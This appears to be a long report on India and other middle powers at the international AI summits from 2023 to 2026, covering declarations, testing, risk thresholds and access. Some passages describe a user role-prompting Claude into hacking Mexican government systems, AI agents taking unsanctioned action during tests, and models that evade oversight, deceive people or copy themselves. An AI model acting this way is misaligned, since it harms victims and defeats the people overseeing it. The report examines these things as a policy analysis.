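# India and other middle powers at the international AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

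## The summits, the states and the kinds of oversight at issue

At the international AI summits, governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to manage advanced artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, so most participating governments are discussing technology made in other countries. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, is the most populous of the countries in this group. Whether India and similar states can influence models built elsewhere is disputed, and the summits are one of the places where they have tried.

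| Official name | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, France | February 2025 |
| India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, India | February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) |

### How a summit works

Each host names its own summit. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note the shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact" and see the last two meetings as a move away from governance and towards innovation. The Swiss have dropped the qualifier. Their officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they had chosen the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

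The host also sets the agenda and draws up the guest list. Each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo informed by a workshop with organisers of the earlier meetings. The UK invited 27 countries and the European Union to the ministers' day at Bletchley, then held a leaders' session for a smaller group on the second day. France planned for more than 90 countries. Attendance was by invitation until the New Delhi summit, which was open to a wider community. Hosting is valuable to a country with no leading AI company of its own because it lets that country decide which questions take priority at one summit, though the next host can change those priorities.

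A summit usually ends with a declaration, a political text that is not legally binding. Officials, including the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do much of the bargaining in advance. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release, announced the agreed declaration on the opening day at Bletchley, while talks were still in progress, so officials must have settled the wording earlier.

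Governments endorse these texts by letting their country's name appear underneath, although news reports often say that they "sign" them. New Zealand, which was not among the states at Bletchley, added its name almost a year later. The wording also gives countries leeway. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) qualifies what countries will do with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced models.

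The summit series has no treaty and no permanent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues contrast it with the UN climate conferences, where states first agreed a convention and its secretariat then organised the annual meetings. The AI summits came first, and any institution would have to develop from them. This arrangement is cheap and lets a prime minister shape an event that he or she will want to succeed, but it leaves no permanent office to keep records or check whether last year's promises were kept.

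There is also no vote on the next host. Velasco and colleagues call the choice ad hoc, though the next host is normally public by the end of each summit. On the first day at Bletchley, the British named South Korea and France as the next hosts. The Seoul Declaration (copy hosted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) looks forward to the gathering in France. In June 2025, Switzerland made known its plan to host. Before the New Delhi meeting, the Swiss government reported that it had secured the funding and prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, and that a final decision was due at the summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin then made the announcement in New Delhi in front of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. The process seems to require mainly a willing government with a budget. The Swiss government puts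 the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs.

### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields. The Bletchley Declaration defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems with comparably harmful capabilities. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may not count now.

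The declaration describes two ways AI could cause serious harm. People may deliberately misuse a model, or developers may lose control of one that behaves in ways they did not intend. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and it calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature" without explaining why.

The reason is how developers make and sell the models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training determines a model's dangerous capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. Developers train a model under one country's laws, but customers and criminals in many other countries can then use it over the internet. Governments in those countries can regulate the local banks and ministries that use the model, but they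 can neither license nor tax the company that trained it.

In December 2025 someone began using Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, to steal data from the Mexican government. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the user told it in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weak points in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft of data. The stolen data included tax and voter records. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the total at 150 gigabytes and says that the attackers sometimes also used ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Live Science's later *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group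 breaching nine agencies over two and a half months, whereas the Claims Journal report describes one unknown user and a period of roughly a month. Both news reports rely on Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, so the details deserve some caution.

American companies built the safeguards that failed, and the people whose records leaked were Mexican. Mexico had taken part in the summit series and is named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), but the statement gave it no power over any developer. The theft of records is far less serious than the "catastrophic" harm that the Bletchley Declaration mentions, and the case provides little evidence of how likely such harm is. It does show that when safeguards built in one country fail, people in another can be harmed.

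Loss of control is harder to illustrate with a victim in another country, but it is no longer only theoretical. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events across ten test runs. An agent that reaches the open internet can connect to a server in Mumbai as easily as to one in London.

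### What makes a state an AI middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. The term refers to states between the great powers and the small ones, and Schwab and colleagues list the usual criteria: material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and whether a country describes itself as a middle power. A country can easily meet some of these criteria but not others. Describing oneself as a middle power has become fashionable. Alanoca and Okolo write that at the New Delhi summit the Indian government championed middle powers as a third path of influence, inspired by a speech by Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister.

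Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applied it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are all drafting AI laws of some consequence, and India's inclusion would also be doubtful given its income per head. They instead define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. Such a country hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy the models and what developers must demonstrate.

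A 2025 California law sets the frontier at 10²⁶ operations, meaning the total calculations performed in training a model. Under this threshold, a state counts as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model at that level by 30 July 2026.

India clearly meets both parts of the definition. It has no developer above the threshold, and its market and place in the summit series show its influence. Velasco and colleagues included India among the sixteen candidates for a possible inner group for talks on advanced AI.

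France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, and the two countries count as middle powers only because estimates put those models below the computing threshold. A single large training run could change France's status. The threshold is also an imperfect proxy for capability, since a skilled developer can get more out of fewer operations. In 2023 the British hosts grouped developers differently, including Mistral AI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the leaders' session on safety testing.

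South Korea also qualifies, and what sets it apart is its law. It is the only country among the twenty jurisdictions that has, of its own accord, legislated binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. (France and Germany have such duties through the European Union, which Schwab and colleagues count as a jurisdiction in its own right.)

The United Kingdom is also in their sample, but it qualifies only if Google DeepMind's models are credited to its American parent company. DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, has its head office in London. The UK also started the summit series, chose the first guests, helped organise the Seoul meeting and founded the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models or researches their risks. Developers let that institute examine their systems by agreement, which gives the UK access that most middle powers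 lack. The UK is therefore more useful as a point of comparison, alongside the United States and China, than as a typical member of the group.

The governments in this group want different things. Many care at least as much about getting a fair share of AI's benefits as about its dangers, and Schwab and colleagues note that for many the benefits are the more pressing concern. At the summits, these governments promote an access agenda, the demand that computing power, models, data and skills be affordable to all countries. India presses this demand in the name of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Access and oversight are compatible goals, but summit declarations are short, so space given to one leaves less for the other.

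### Five forms of coordinated oversight

Coordinated oversight is any arrangement in which several states jointly study, test, set limits for or regulate frontier AI. Governments that say they favour it can mean very different things. The forms below are listed from weakest to strongest, with stronger forms leaving less freedom to the company that builds the model.

1. Shared science. Governments pool evidence on what models can do and how they fail, and each draws its own conclusions. The Bletchley Declaration promised support for an international research network, and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union followed it with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A developer is free to ignore the results.

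2. Voluntary company promises. At Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe gave the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government explained that they would take input from governments and safety institutes in setting the thresholds at which they would consider risks unmanageable. The company still draws the line, and the commitments give no government a penalty to impose if it later moves it.

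3. Joint testing. Several states examine models themselves instead of taking the developer's word. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the backing of leaders and companies at Bletchley for working together on this; neither India nor China was in that group. The weak spot is access, which mostly depends on the developer's consent. Independent evaluators complain, according to Schwab and colleagues, that access is inconsistent and that they get days with a model where they would need weeks.

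4. Agreed risk thresholds. States name a level of capability or risk beyond which they expect severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations undertook to work on such thresholds, for instance for help with building biological or chemical weapons. That was a promise to develop proposals, and agreement is difficult even on a crude measure such as computing power. EU law presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ training operations. South Korea starts at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the stricter European duties and outside the Korean category altogether.

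5. Binding rules with inspection. The law obliges developers to meet set standards, and an authority can check and punish. The European Union comes nearest. Its AI Office can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluations, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, though critics say that it lacks the staff for the job. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no middle power that imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

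The ranking is rough, since a testing programme with real access to unreleased models may restrain a company more than a threshold that exists only on paper. Supporting one form does not commit a government to the next, and many states that welcome shared science would resist foreign inspectors. The forms also differ in what a middle power needs to take part. Any country with good researchers can add to the science. Inspection requires either the cooperation of the government where the developer is based or a market that the developer cannot afford to lose. The EU has such a market, but it is much less certain that India does, alone or with others.

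## Bletchley Park in 2023 and India's first stated position

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. States with no frontier developer now had the American and Chinese governments on record about the risks of AI, and kept almost complete freedom over their own domestic policy.

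### What the governments agreed

The countries accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The UK government's text does not estimate how likely such harm is or give an example of a catastrophe. Diplomats can still quote the sentence at later meetings to any endorsing government that treats the risk as imaginary.

The wording on loss of control is more guarded. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. The countries say the problem arises partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, so the models are hard to predict.

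Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired a round table that discussed a pause in frontier AI development, which the declaration does not mention. According to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its members thought that current models posed no existential risk but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. They suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development, but said this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading the rules.

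Under the declaration, developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The countries only "encourage" companies to give "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans to monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. No government gained a right to see test results, and a company that kept its plans secret would face no penalty. With a right of access and penalties, this passage could have been the most valuable one for India, because it concerns foreign companies that India cannot license.

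The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", meaning that each country would write its own. They also promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024, and they backed a joint scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The declaration commits governments only to shared science, the weakest of the five forms of coordinated oversight.

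Some people at Bletchley wanted much more. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several of their proposals, including that voluntary commitments should eventually become law and that governments should test models early in training as well as around release. Another was that regulators should presume any model above a certain level of capability to be dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe. The summary does not name the proposers. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

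### Clauses for cautious and developing states

A government that wanted few new rules could easily endorse the declaration. The countries recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and left each state free to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The European Union, which was preparing a strict AI law, and India, which was not preparing one, could therefore both endorse the text.

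The pro-innovation clause has a precedent from the G20, a group of large economies that India chaired in 2023. Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI* quotes the promise its leaders made in New Delhi that September, of a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would make the most of AI while allowing for its dangers. The Bletchley wording is nearly identical. Officials probably reused language that their governments had already cleared, since sixteen of the G20's twenty members at the time were also at Bletchley. This is only weak evidence of Indian influence on the text, because the United States, China and the UK had agreed to the same phrase and had their own reasons to like it.

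The G20 leaders had also promised "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all twenty members, including Russia, full marks for keeping that promise, so the promise probably required little of them.

In its passages on developing countries, the declaration refers to "bridging the digital divide", the gap between those who have computers, connections and skills and those who do not. It welcomes policies to help these countries with capacity building, which here means training people and equipping institutions. It offers no money, chips or access to models. Separately, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa.

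The chair's summary attributes most opinions to "participants", so it is hard to tell what Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia individually asked for. Some participants said that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel the effects of its use. Others ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical conditions for AI safety. This makes access a safety demand, because a country without computing power cannot test a model for itself. The point about testing is fair, but cheap computing would not give a country access to an unreleased model in California.

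### India's warning about social media

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state for electronics and information technology, spoke for India in the opening plenary. Daily Excelsior's *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, a news agency report, has the fullest quotations. He said governments had learned over ten to fifteen years that letting innovation "get ahead of regulation" had exposed their citizens to the toxic content, false information and weaponised platforms of today's social media. He said they should not let the same happen with AI. He asked for a new framework that would make platforms more accountable for their users' safety and for harm to them.

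He was also enthusiastic about AI, which he expected to speed up the growth of India's digital economy. That economy had grown from about 4.5 per cent of GDP to about 11 per cent, and the target was 20 per cent by 2025–26. According to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he told the plenary that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had argued for years that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape technology and its regulation.

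The same ministry had taken a very different position seven months earlier, in April 2023, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, told parliament in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* adds that he acknowledged risks of bias, lost privacy and unclear responsibility for harm. By June Chandrasekhar was promising regulation "through the prism of user harm", according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). In August, Udayavani's analysis *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called the change a U-turn and noted that the ministry now meant to cover AI in a planned Digital India Act.

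"U-turn" may be too strong. Vaishnaw had ruled out controls on the growth of AI, while Chandrasekhar was asking for platforms to answer for what their products do to users, and a government can want that accountability without wanting to control AI's growth. The next answer to parliament from his Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) fits this reading. On 6 December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, members asked whether the government was considering any policy on AI or global rules for it. In the reply, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), Chandrasekhar acknowledged a need for guardrails but pointed to existing internet law and a new data protection act. He named no AI law in preparation, listed much the same risks as Vaishnaw had, and did not mention catastrophic harm or the Bletchley Declaration.

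The comparison with social media also limits what India was asking for. A social media company harms people mainly through a service they use, so a government can act against the service inside its own borders. Rules of that kind would cover a chatbot that gives an Indian teenager dangerous advice, but not a criminal abroad who uses a model to break into an Indian hospital's computers, or a model that escapes its developer's control during testing. In his speech, as reported, Chandrasekhar did not propose checking models before release.

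Even so, he was more willing to regulate early than Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI. Shortly before the summit, Camrose told PoliticsHome that Britain's new online safety law could not be the model for AI. He wanted policymakers to act on "measurable, observable evidence" rather than worries about what might happen. The two ministers met at Bletchley, where, according to IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, they promised to work together on user harm in the coming months.

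### What Britain, the United States and China wanted

In September 2023 the UK set five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a continuing international process, safety measures by individual organisations, joint research on testing, and examples of AI used for good. The UK also had a national interest in the summit. A speaker at Chatham House the week before the summit said the world was split between American innovation, Chinese industry and European regulation, and that the UK, like most countries, fitted none of these blocs and was looking for a role. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) saw considerable advantages for Britain in leading on AI safety and no obvious downsides.

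China's endorsement was central to the British claim of success. Some had opposed inviting China, and others had thought an agreement with it impossible. In his closing speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said "both were wrong" and argued that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

China signed the declaration and also took part in the discussions. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the round table on unpredictable leaps in AI capability, whose members concluded that promised benefits were no reason to skip or rush safety testing. The chair's summary lists China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, beside South Korean and African Union plans. Beijing gave up little by endorsing the declaration, since the text lets every state classify risks under its own laws.

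US President Joe Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened (University of Southampton, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). During the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute in London, which a British speaker welcomed at an event whose transcript Brookings (2023) published. Some media reports claimed that the Americans had "upstaged" their hosts. The more lasting consequence for middle powers was that the government with legal authority over most frontier developers had created its own body to examine them, and its cooperation with other countries would be voluntary.

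### The testing session on the second day

On 2 November ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to discuss testing. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eighteen of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration were absent, including India, China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the Netherlands. No government from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East took part.

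Sunak described the participants as "like-minded governments". They were the G7 countries, the EU and three partners from Asia and the Pacific. Australia and Singapore took part without having a frontier developer, so having one cannot have been a condition for entry. China's absence is easy to understand because the session covered national security risks. India's absence is harder to explain, but rank may be part of the reason, since the chair's summary describes the day's participants as "world leaders and their deputies" and India had sent a minister of state. Chandrasekhar spent the second day in ministerial round tables on shared risks and on using AI in public services.

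The companies in the session agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Sunak had complained that until then only the developers tested new models for safety, and the UK government's statement of the outcome partly addresses this. It provides for tests before and after release, focused on dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", work towards shared methods and exchange staff. Sunak also thanked the companies for deepening the UK's "privileged access" to their models.

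The division of labour in testing matters most for India. Each government would arrange outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries", working with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The results would go to countries where the model was to be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Under this plan, American officials could test an American model, with British help, before its release in India. Indian officials would learn the result only if the testers judged it safe to pass on. The statement preserves the right of governments to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but a government that has not seen the tests would have little evidence for deciding when to use that right.

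There are good reasons to keep the group small. Test results on biological weapons or hacking can help an attacker, and companies are more willing to show unreleased models to two governments than to twenty-eight. The participants also undertook to "look to support" testing capabilities in developing countries "as appropriate". But India was still outside the group, although its minister had asked the day before for a coalition of nations to make the rules.

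### The Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar spoke as chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group founded in 2020, and invited all the countries to its December meeting in New Delhi. Japan was formally lead chair for 2023, and India's turn came in 2024. The day after the summit ended, The Morung Express' *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* (2023) reported that the New Delhi meeting would take the discussion of risks further. The partnership had 29 members, according to The Hindu, and China was not one of them.

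Modi opened the meeting on 12 December by asking for much more than his minister had in England. He warned of deepfakes, cyberattacks and terrorists with AI weapons, and called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI. In PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he said the framework would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He said countries had to complete it "within a given time limit" but did not propose a date. He also asked Indian officials and experts to consider an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities, a rough version of what later summits would call risk thresholds. In a statement to parliament six days earlier, his government had announced no new domestic AI law.

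The Global Partnership on AI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), approved the next day, does not take up the request. It contains no testing protocols, deadline or mention of the word "frontier". The risks it lists include disinformation, unemployment, opaque systems and threats to human rights. The partnership's members wanted it to be a "nodal initiative", a central point for cooperation on AI innovation and governance, but gave it no power over any developer. They mention the Bletchley Declaration once, as a step towards working together.

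The text is much more specific on access. Members supported India's intention to promote "equitable access to critical resources for AI research and innovation", including computing, diverse datasets, algorithms, software and testing facilities. They wanted this done through projects that respect intellectual property and data protection law. They also made farming a new priority and promised to seek more members among low- and middle-income countries. No member pledged a specific amount of money or computing power, so India still had to find the resources to carry out the aims they had supported.

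Outlook Business' *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration* (2023) quotes Chandrasekhar as saying that the council met for four and a half hours and reached a unanimous result. That helps to explain the partnership's appeal to India. As incoming chair, India could put access near the centre of the declaration, whereas at Bletchley it was one guest among many and missed the session with the companies. Business Standard (2023) reported that Modi also presented the meeting as a way to ensure the Global South would not be the last to benefit from AI. China was not a member of the partnership, so India had less competition as a voice for developing countries. These motives are inferred from India's actions, and India never left the summit series.

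The partnership's weakness was that it worked through expert groups and applied projects and had no privileged access to unreleased models. In December 2023 the members had promised to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". On 3–4 July 2024 they met again in New Delhi under Indian chairmanship and merged it with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation made up largely of rich economies. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined body, of which 38 were OECD members and only six were not.

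India was one of the six, and the Global Partnership on AI's New Delhi Declaration (2024) protects their position. All members take part equally in decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and new members and priorities need consensus. The ministers were more direct about risk than in December, singling out "advanced AI systems" and naming safety, security and malicious use. They were vaguer about access. They still wanted to bridge digital divides, but they dropped the passage on shared computing, datasets and algorithms. Modi's testing protocols did not appear in this text either.

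The merged partnership has grown slowly. In February 2026, when ministers met again in India, the Global Partnership on AI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members.

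## Seoul in 2024, where leaders and ministers signed different texts

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. As at Bletchley, leaders held a small meeting and ministers a larger one, but in Seoul each meeting produced its own declaration. The leaders met online on the first evening and endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The ministers met in Seoul the next afternoon and endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is longer and much more precise about dangerous models. India endorsed only the ministers' statement, which is the most specific text on frontier risk it has endorsed in the series.

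The lists of endorsing countries come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The last row of the table shows countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither Seoul text.

| Countries | Leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States, and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
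| Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | No | No |

### Invitations, absences and China's missing name

India was absent from the leaders' declaration because it was not invited to the leaders' session. The Korean president's office had invited only the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of bodies such as the UN and the OECD, according to Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. These governments, together with South Korea and the EU, were the same ones that had discussed testing with the companies on the second day at Bletchley, so the hosts probably reused the list. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the invitations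 as the same for both summits.

Modi was not invited to the session, so India's general election, with voting from 19 April to 1 June, cannot explain his absence. Taking part also did not require travel or much time. The session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, and Japan's prime minister took part by video message, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The election may have influenced whom India sent to the ministers' meeting. The official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes India but doesn't name governments' representatives. In March, before voting began, India had sent a minister of state to a conference on technology and democracy in Seoul, according to the Embassy of India there. If it sent someone more junior in May, the election would be an obvious reason, but that is a guess. A junior representative would not have been unusual, since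 Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who met a German state secretary there, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024).

Governments could also endorse the ministers' statement without attending. Eight of the 27 countries that endorsed it are not on the participants list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Two of the three African endorsements came from governments that apparently sent nobody. Shortly before the summit, Brazil was still considering its invitation because it was hosting a G20 event the same week, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The G20 event may explain why Brazil did not attend, but not why it did not endorse the statement from home, as the Netherlands did.

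China, by contrast, sent officials to Seoul who joined the discussions on safety, but it was the only government on the participants list that did not endorse the ministerial statement. The official list of endorsing countries does not include China, and both The Independent and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported at the time that it had not joined. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives signed the statement, but the foundation may have been thinking of Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company that joined a separate set of commitments the day before.

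China's reasons can only be inferred. The ministers wrote that they were putting into practice the priorities discussed on the first day, so by signing, China would have endorsed the follow-up to a meeting that had excluded it. China may also have objected to the passage on outside testing, which concerns models developed in the endorsing countries and would therefore have covered Chinese ones. This second explanation is weaker, because the wording is mild and the United States accepted it with many more companies affected.

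### South Korea as host

South Korea was the first middle power to host a summit in the series, and it used that role to widen the theme beyond safety. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the president added innovation and inclusivity. By inclusivity he meant that everyone should benefit from AI regardless of where they live or how much they earn. In *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, a science ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that South Korea would present safety, innovation and inclusivity to the world as the goals of AI governance. Both Seoul texts adopted all three.

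South Korea also had commercial aims. Yoon wanted it to become the third AI power after the United States and China, and its electronics companies make the chips that AI runs on. Korean officials presented low-power chips as an answer to AI's growing demand for electricity, and the ministers' statement encourages companies to use "low-power AI chips", an unusually specific product for a diplomatic text. Yoon also announced plans for a Korean AI safety institute, and 14 companies agreed to a Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development and shared benefits.

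His government had failed to pass its AI bill at home before the summit, so South Korea was asking other countries to agree on AI governance without having a law of its own. Parliament passed one later, and in February 2026 the Korean science minister described the country's experience with it in New Delhi, as IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) reported. Hosting the summit may have helped keep AI governance on the agenda in Seoul, though South Korea had other strong reasons to legislate.

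Critics said the extra themes diluted the summits' focus on safety, the one thing that distinguished the series from other AI diplomacy, and CSIS saw some merit in the criticism. The ministers' statement gives it little support. The statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs go well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The extra themes may have had a greater effect on later summits, because South Korea had established that a host could treat other goals as equal to safety. French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

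The wider theme suited India, which has since described the summit mainly in those terms. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN said in a statement that "ethics, inclusion, and responsible deployment" became prominent in Seoul and that attention widened beyond frontier risks. This account is selective, since India also accepted several paragraphs at the summit on biological weapons and models that escape human control.

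India's access agenda gained little from the new theme. The ministers promised to support AI education and recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries. They also promised easier access to "AI-related resources" for small companies, universities and individuals, but did not say that countries with plenty of computing power should share it with those that have little. Five months earlier in New Delhi, the members of the Global Partnership on AI had at least named the resources they wanted to share.

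### What the ministers agreed about frontier risk

The ministers gave the examples that the Bletchley Declaration lacks, describing two kinds of model that could pose severe risks.

One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. "Non-state actors" covers terrorists and criminals but not a government's own weapons programme. The ministers wanted to judge such a model "without appropriate mitigations", that is, by what it could do if its safeguards were missing or failed. This is sensible because users regularly find ways around safeguards. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook gives a would-be poisoner some help, and the ministers did not say how much more help would count as meaningful.

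The other danger is a model that could evade human oversight. As examples, the ministers listed getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies or changes itself without a person's permission. They referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do these things, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do without being asked. A test for one can miss the other, because a model that can copy itself may never try. The ministers admitted that they needed more evidence about models that act on their own. Still, they described this danger two years before Britain's AI Security Institute published its account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action during tests.

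These examples do not include hacking, although the Bletchley Declaration had named cybersecurity as a concern. The list is open-ended, so a government could argue that hacking belongs on it. An explicit mention would have been useful for a country like India, which runs many public services on digital systems.

The ministers also recognised that governments have an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests by someone other than the developer. This role covers frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. India has no frontier developer, so it accepted a responsibility it would not have to carry out and gained no right to other governments' results. The text India endorsed therefore included the division of labour from the second day at Bletchley.

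Another sentence is more useful to a country that imports its models. In it, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks from the "deployment and use" of frontier models in their own countries, as well as from the models' design and development. If an Indian regulator wanted to see test results before letting banks or hospitals adopt a foreign model, it could point out that the United States had also accepted that governments have this role. However, the sentence covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", so it does not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

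The statement also lists factors that governments may consider when they assess a model, including its capabilities and propensities, how well its safeguards resist attack, how people could foreseeably misuse it, where it is deployed and how many people it reaches. The ministers added that testing methods should reflect the world's cultural and linguistic diversity. Such testing has practical value for India because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Bengali.

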